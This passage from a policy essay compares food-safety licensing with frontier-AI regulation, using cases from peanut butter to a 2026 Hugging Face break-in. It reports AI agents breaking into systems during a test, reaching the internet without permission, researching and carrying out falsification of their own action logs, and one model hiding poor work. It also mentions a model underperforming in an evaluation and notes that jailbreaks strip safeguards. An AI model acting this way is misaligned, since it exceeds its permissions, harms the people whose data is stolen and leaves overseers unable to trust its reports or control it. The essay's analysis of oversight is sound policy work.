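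Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their remit covered what the agents did and why, but not OpenAI's response or planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that, in some drafting and redaction decisions, it had considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR was unusually open about this pressure, which is a milder form of what a food auditor who needs the next contract faces.

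Some of the records were also unreliable. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the logs of their own actions, and that about 7% of the logs it evaluated contained small falsifications. Peanut Corporation's managers falsified safety certificates, but inspectors could compare those with the laboratory's copies, so an AI developer similarly needs logs that the model cannot access.

### Which failures a licence could have prevented

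| Case | Harm | Rule in force | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut Corporation, 2008–2009 | 714 ill, 9 deaths | Ban on adulterated food, occasional state inspection | The company concealed positive tests, and an auditor gave it top marks |
| Melamine, 2008 | About 294,000 ill, 6 deaths | Ban on harmful additions, protein testing | The test measured nitrogen, and officials delayed the warning |
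| Jensen Farms, 2011 | 147 ill, 33 deaths | Guidance without legal force | The auditor saw untreated wash water and passed the farm |
| Tara flour, 2022 | 393 reports, no deaths | Approval for additives, with a self-declared exemption | Nobody had to show the FDA any evidence |
| Boar's Head, 2024 | 61 ill, 10 deaths | Grant of inspection, hazard plan, daily inspectors | Officials recorded violations but let production continue |
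| Hugging Face, 2026 | No reported injuries, stolen data and passwords | State law on safety frameworks, the company's own controls | OpenAI did not run its monitors and missed early warnings |

A licence would probably have helped most at Jensen Farms. A binding condition that wash water must contain disinfectant is cheap to meet and easy to check, and the auditor had noticed the problem. Requiring approval before sale would have kept tara flour out of the crumbles if everyone had obeyed. But Canada requires a safety assessment for novel foods, and a smoothie containing tara flour was still sold there. Canadian inspectors did not tell businesses to stop selling the flour until September 2023, more than a year after the American recall.

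At Peanut Corporation, a duty to report positive tests would have depended on the honesty of people who were forging certificates. A stronger condition would require the laboratory to send its results directly to the regulator. Chinese officials could hardly have written a condition against a chemical they were not looking for, but a duty to publish serious complaints quickly would have shortened the poisoning by weeks. Boar's Head already had a licence, but it needed a condition that took effect automatically, such as a shutdown after a set number of repeat violations unless a senior official signed a public explanation for keeping the plant open.

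Release approval, which Microsoft's Brad Smith considers the most important measure, would not have applied to the model responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. The useful conditions would apply to the company's own computers, much as a food licence applies to a plant. A regulator could require companies to monitor any model above some level of ability whenever it uses software tools, including during tests, and to halt when any agent reaches the internet without permission. The second condition would have required OpenAI to stop in late May, six weeks before the attack.

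Reporting rules also had a gap. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only where this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so it is arguable whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. A licence could require reports of attacks that hurt nobody, as well as an outside investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent inquiries that trace such behaviour back to the training that produced it, which could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report wanted the law to compel the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes.

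OpenAI has since adopted a rule that would suit a licence. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like a critical limit in a cannery, the rule sets a number and an action, and staff can follow it without working out the agents' motives. An inspector could check the logs to see how long staff took over each alert. Inspectors at Jarratt had equivalent information for a year, so the licence would also have to say what the regulator must do when the company misses the deadline.

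## Arguments about general-purpose and dual-use products

Most food law deals with hazards that nobody wants and that a company can remove while keeping the food. Jensen Farms, for example, could have put disinfectant in its wash water without spoiling its cantaloupes. But customers pay for many of the AI abilities that worry governments, so critics of the comparison doubt that rules written for food can cover them.

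### When the hazard is also the product

Finding flaws in software is the clearest example of a dual-use skill. A model reads a program's code, notices that the program accepts a message without checking its length, and writes an overlong message to see whether the program crashes. A defender needs these steps to confirm the flaw and later to test the repair. An attacker needs them too, plus one more that turns the crash into control of the computer. Pasteurisation kills the *Salmonella* in milk without ruining the milk, but nobody knows how to remove the attacker's skill from a model without also removing the defender's. Filtering the training data is more promising for dangerous biology, because few customers need to build a virus, while every careful programmer needs to know what makes code insecure.

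A developer can still try to separate attack from defence by letting the model find and repair flaws but not write working attacks. This boundary is unclear because security researchers often send software makers a demonstration attack to prove that a flaw matters, since the makers may otherwise ignore it. A safeguard classifier therefore has to infer the purpose of a request from its wording. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for help with flaws comes from an attacker, and the classifier blocks 95% of attackers' requests and 1% of all others. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 95 from attackers and 999 from honest programmers. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it added a classifier that also blocked more harmless coding work.

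Like general-purpose AI, some foods have hazards that no company can remove. Peanut protein is nourishing for most people but can kill someone with a severe allergy. Federal hazard rules, published online in the eCFR, therefore require plants to keep allergens out of their other foods and to label the foods that contain them. Peanut labels work because people with allergies can read them and avoid the food. Labeling an AI model as good at finding software flaws would not protect potential victims and might help an attacker choose a model.

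Pesticides, which farmers use on food, are a closer match for general-purpose AI. A pesticide is useful because it is poisonous. The US Environmental Protection Agency approves each product for named uses after weighing its benefits against its risks, and anyone who applies it in a way the label forbids breaks the law. Only certified applicators and people they supervise may use the most dangerous products. Anthropic similarly gave a version of Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards only to a small group of trusted organisations.

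American law regulates the farm product that most resembles a dangerous AI ability through product approval and user licences, rather than a hazard plan. This supports the argument for requiring government approval of the strongest models. The approach would help much less with open-weight models, which spread without a dealer who could check the buyers.

### A product with no fixed use

A food plant must analyse the "known or reasonably foreseeable hazards" of each type of food it makes, using illness data, scientific reports and its own experience. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable uses of the food, including unintended ones. In 2016, flour from General Mills infected 63 people in 24 states with toxin-producing *E. coli*, and some of them had eaten or handled raw dough. A miller can foresee that some flour will be used for bread and some for raw cookie dough, even though it cannot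 know how a particular bag will be used.

A general-purpose model may end up in a children's toy or a bank's fraud department, and no developer can list every use. Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024), who examine in *An FDA for AI?* whether drug-style approval would suit the strongest models, see a deeper problem. Drug regulators face a long but manageable list of possible harms and know where to look for most of them, such as liver damage. With AI, people may be unable to put probabilities on the harms they can name, and may fail to imagine others. Carpenter and Ezell add that people tend to treat the worst event on record as the worst possible. For example, stress tests in American housing finance before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

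A developer can partly avoid this difficulty by starting its analysis from harmful outcomes instead of uses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does this and names four: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An attack on a hospital's computers is the same hazard whether the company sold the model as a tutor or as a programmer's assistant. The break-in at Hugging Face was a cyberattack, so it was already on the list, but OpenAI had not foreseen the route. A company can use a short list of outcomes to decide what to watch for, but its staff still have to work out how each one could happen.

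The list also leaves out most ordinary harms, such as a wrong drug dose in a doctor's notes. Their likelihood depends mostly on how the model is used, and the hospital or software firm that chose the use can foresee them better than the model's developer can.

### Passing a hazard to the customer

Section 117.136 of the federal food rules lets a supplier leave a hazard uncontrolled if a later company will deal with it. Suppose a spice company sells untreated pepper to a soup factory that will boil it. The spice company must state in the documents sent with the pepper that it is "not processed to control" *Salmonella*. It must also get a written assurance each year that the factory has and follows a procedure for killing the bacteria. Under section 117.137, the factory must then act on its promise and keep records showing that it did. If the pepper goes through a wholesaler, the wholesaler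 must pass on the warning and sell only to buyers who promise to control the hazard or to get the same promise from their own customers. The supplier needs no assurance for foods such as cocoa beans, which nobody could eat without the processing that removes the hazard.

AI developers and the companies that build on their models could divide their duties in the same way, with each company responsible for the hazards it can control. A hospital that installs a note-taking tool knows its patients and could promise to check every dose against a drug database. It could not promise to stop the underlying model from hiding poor work, as GPT-6 Astra did. The developer would remain responsible for that hazard because only it can change how it trains the model. A developer could also supply a security firm with a less restricted model for finding software flaws, along with a notice that the model will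 write attack code on request. The firm would promise in writing to use it only on systems whose owners had agreed.

The EU's AI Act contains half of this arrangement. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of what the models can and cannot do, with an exemption for many open-source models. But it does not require developers to obtain a promise in return. Most developers impose terms of use, which customers accept by ticking a box. A customer who breaks these terms risks losing the account, whereas a soup factory that ignores its assurance breaks the law.

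The food version has hardly been tested, because the FDA stopped enforcing the requirement for written assurances in January 2018, after companies said that some supply chains would need vastly more of them than the agency had expected. FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Preventive Controls, Foreign Supplier Verification Programs* (2022) continued that policy pending a new rule. National Law Review noted that suppliers must still disclose the hazards they have not controlled, but their customers do not have to promise to act on that information.

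An AI developer could use software to collect 100,000 customer assurances in a day, so the paperwork would be manageable. Making sure that customers keep their word would be harder. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the companies deploying a model often lack the expertise, money and access to test it properly. A regulator would have to check whether a sample of customers had kept their promises, as food inspectors can check a factory's boiling records.

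The soup factory also has its own reasons to boil the pepper, since it could otherwise poison its customers and be sued. But someone who wants to use a model to break into computers will sign a false assurance, and the developer of an open-weight model has no list of customers to ask. The ingredient rule can therefore help prevent accidents in products built on hosted models, but it can help prevent misuse only where the developer knows its customers well enough to trust their assurances.

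### Planning for an enemy

An ordinary hazard analysis estimates how severe each hazard would be and how probable it is without controls. Nobody can estimate that probability for a poisoner, who looks for the weakest point and moves to another when a company protects it. The 2011 Food Safety Modernization Act therefore called for measures against deliberate contamination, and the FDA issued a separate rule in 2016, *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration*. The rule describes a 2013 case in which a contract worker at Aqlifoods, a Japanese frozen food company, contaminated several products with the pesticide malathion before they were packed. At least 2,843 people fell mildly ill, and the company recalled 6.4 million packages.

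Under the rule, a plant assesses its vulnerable points rather than the probability of an attack. According to eCFR's *Food Defense Measures*, the plant considers, at each production step, how much harm a contaminant would do, how easily someone could reach the food, and whether an attacker could succeed. In FDA's example, a 50,000-gallon tank of a liquid ingredient holds enough for 800,000 one-cup servings, so the plant treats all 800,000 as at risk. A ten-gallon tank of vitamin spray also matters if its contents go onto 100,000 servings of cereal.

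The plant must consider attacks by its own staff, which the FDA regards as the greatest threat. It must also generally judge each step as if the existing locks were not there. If a mixing tank would be a serious weakness without its lock, it goes on the list, and the lock becomes a control that staff must check and record. A tank that nobody could open without disrupting the whole line can stay off the list, because its design protects it.

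An AI company could use the same method. Its vulnerable points would include the computers that store a model's parameters, the service that lets customers fine-tune it, and the connections that agents use to reach the internet. The rule about locks would apply especially well, because an attacker who jailbreaks a model or steals its parameters gets its abilities without its safeguards. Since July 2026, a company would also have reason to treat its own agents as possible inside attackers.

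The FDA accepted that most defences against a poisoner cannot be scientifically validated, because they restrict access to the food instead of killing pathogens in it. It therefore did not require the validation and product testing that it requires in plans for ordinary hazards. AI developers, however, can measure how well their safeguards work by paying people to attack them and counting how often the attacks succeed, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

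The FDA also showed how to judge the cost of such a rule without knowing how likely an attack is. It estimated the cost at $280 million to $490 million a year, including foreign plants, and left the benefits unquantified. It then calculated how many attacks the rule would have to prevent to pay for itself. The result was 28 to 48 attacks a year like those the United States had already suffered, or one terrorist attack that killed thousands every 270 to 460 years. The second figure implies that the agency valued preventing such an attack at about $130 billion. One commenter noted that the known American attacks had involved restaurants or donated food rather than the kind of plant the rule covers. The economic case therefore rests on rare catastrophes. By the same method, an AI rule that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented one $1 trillion disaster every 1,000 years.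 Somebody would still have to judge whether the rule could do that. The food rule's record provides no evidence, because such attacks are too rare for a decade of data to show whether it works.

The rule is a good model for protecting an AI company against theft and sabotage, but a weaker one for preventing misuse by customers. In a food plant, the attacker is an intruder who harms the customers. When someone pays for a model and uses it to break into a hospital's computers, the attacker is a customer, so checks on buyers, like those for dangerous pesticides, are more useful than security at the company.

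This difference also affects who should be exempt. The FDA exempted businesses with less than $10 million a year in human food sales, on the ground that poisoners would prefer large, well-known brands. One objector thought the exemption would show terrorists which plants were unprotected. The FDA replied that the rule still covered 97% to 98% of the market for packaged food, and that covering everyone would almost triple the cost. Exempting small companies is reasonable for food, because a poisoner can hurt only the people who eat a company's products, but a hacker needs only one capable model, however few customers its developer has. California's main duties under SB 53 also depend on revenue, so a smaller company with an equally capable model would escape most of them. For misuse, a threshold based on what the model can do would make more sense.

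### Approving each model before release

According to Carpenter and Ezell, a regulator's power to refuse approval makes companies take its tests seriously. Companies test more than they otherwise would, and they try to keep the regulator's trust because they will need its approval for their next product.

In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, bases her case on thalidomide. She recounts how a company applied in 1960 to sell the drug in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer in her first month on the job, found the evidence of safety inadequate and refused to approve it despite repeated visits from the company. In other countries, at least 10,000 children were born with severe defects after their mothers took the drug. Javorsky wants AI developers to bear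 the same burden of proof as drug companies. She also argues that requiring approval ended a race to the bottom in medicine, because companies that tested their drugs no longer lost out to those that didn't.

Opponents argue that people die while waiting for regulators to approve products. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Kevin Hassett's remark about drugs, cites the heart medicine propranolol, which the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. It also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which many AI models stay current. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of those years are spent on laboratory work and trials, and the FDA aims to review a finished application within about a year. But the agency requires the trials, and Carpenter and Ezell agree that the required experiments, not the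 final decision, account for most of the cost of approval. An AI regulator that required laboratory trials like the 2025 trial with novices would delay every major model for months.

When a model can find software flaws, the order in which people get it matters more than the length of the delay. Defenders who get it a month before everyone else can repair many flaws before attackers have access. Withholding it from everyone leaves the flaws in place, and a rival's model may find them first. Even *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* accepts that defenders should get early access to powerful tools. A regulator could therefore release a model in stages, which would give its critics less to object to than a refusal.

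Javorsky concedes several of the other objections. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She attributes part of the decline to officials who fear blame for a bad approval more than for a slow one. She also accepts that the expense shuts out many smaller companies, which often have the most original ideas. The AI Now Institute worries that approval could turn into "check-box certification" or come under the influence of the companies it governs.

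The worry about political favour applies at least as strongly to a government that has no approval system. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) opposes an FDA for AI because officials could use it to punish companies they dislike. He nevertheless thinks that informal intervention, as in the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the delay of an OpenAI model, might be worse. Under a formal system, officials would have to give technical reasons in public, scientists could criticise those reasons and companies could appeal. He wants Congress to write a statute that covers only significant risks and limits the regulator.

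Carpenter and Ezell are more concerned with whether approval could work at all. Patients take the same molecule that the company tested, but an AI model changes when a customer fine-tunes it or connects it to new software tools. A model that finds few software flaws in a plain chat may find many more once it can run programs and try again after each failure. Someone would have to decide which changes need a new approval. A model can also do harm before anyone applies for approval. A drug that fails testing doesn't go on to reach patients, but an unreleased model can be stolen, and the one behind the Hugging Face break-in did its damage during a test.

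Enforcement is difficult even for drugs. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. In AI, small laboratories might train models without telling anyone, although the largest training runs need so much computing that data centre owners could report them. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving AI models may not exist yet, mainly because tests would be hard to enforce and there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They think this could change. The 1906 food and drug act gave officials no power to stop a drug before sale, but they gained it over decades as the science of testing improved. European drug regulators were once more lenient but moved towards the American standard, so a race to the bottom between countries is not inevitable.

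### What changes under a facility licence

Many of these objections concern approval of individual products, which the FDA does not generally require for food (Carpenter 2024, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). A licence for an AI developer's premises and methods would avoid much of the delay, since a company in good standing could release a model without seeking approval, as a Canadian soup maker can sell a new flavour. Nobody would have to decide whether a fine-tuned model counts as new. The licence would also cover unreleased models, which approval before sale would miss.

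A regulator would still struggle with hazards nobody had imagined, although some conditions, such as stopping an agent that reaches the internet without permission, work without anyone having to predict what the agent would do there. Compliance would still cost small companies more relative to their size, but they would pay mainly for one set of controls instead of new trials for every model.

Political favouritism could become a bigger danger, because suspending a licence might stop everything a company makes. A government might go easy on a dominant AI company because it remembered the infant formula shortage, or threaten to suspend the licence of a company it disfavoured. Publishing the grounds for suspension and holding prompt hearings would reduce the danger.

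*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that drug-style approval of a tool that produces text would be an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs. Licensing the company instead of the model doesn't settle this free speech objection, since English governments once controlled books partly by limiting who could own a printing press. A developer would have a strong complaint if it could lose its licence over opinions in its model's output, but a much weaker one if the licence conditions concerned stolen parameters, unmonitored agents and late incident reports.

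A facility licence depends on inspection, and an AI regulator's staff would get to know the same few companies very well. That makes AI Now's worry about regulatory capture more serious for AI than for food.

### Licensing the developer, the model or the use

A licence could cover the developer, the model or the use. The FDA already reviews some medical devices that contain AI according to their stated purpose, such as reading scans. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted by AI Now Institute, proposed a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely and perhaps to develop one.

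| Licence for | What it could do about finding software flaws | Harms it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Require security against theft, monitoring of agents and checks on customers | Faults that customers add later, and models from unlicensed developers |
| The model | Test its ability to attack and decide who gets it first | Break-ins during development, and abilities gained after approval |
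| The use | Give certified security testers a less restricted version | Attackers who never apply, and faults that many products share |

A developer licence would do little about the cooking app with the dangerous bean recipe, because an anonymous user's fine-tuning caused the fault. A regulator could also require a licence from everyone who modifies a model, but then it would have to supervise hobbyists and students, most of whom will never cause serious harm.

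Model approval is best at catching dangerous abilities that are already present when the company applies. A regulator would learn that a new model can find security flaws faster than defenders can repair them, unless the model performed below its ability in the test. But after release, the approved model might behave quite differently in a product its developer had never seen.

Licensing the use would catch many of these problems, because an evaluator can test a hospital's tool on the notes the hospital writes. It would also place the burden on companies that profit from risky uses and spare low-risk tools such as a student's essay helper. But it would not stop a criminal who downloads a model and never applies for a license. If 500 licensed tools used the same model, each evaluator might also see one odd failure and miss the pattern. Regulators could combine the three approaches, as American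 law does for the most dangerous pesticides. The maker must register its factory, the government approves the product for named uses, and the person who applies it needs a certificate.

Some harms would get past all three. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies, includes harms for which no single company is responsible. Its example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many firms interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. Each program might have passed its own test. Critch and Russell see a precedent in the control of lead in food, where the amount in one meal can be too small to notice but the total over years damages the brain. Regulators can handle lead by looking at people's whole diets and setting limits on many products at once.

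Stock exchanges now halt all trading when prices fall too far, no matter which program started the fall, but the emergency brake Brad Smith wants for AI would stop one system at a time.
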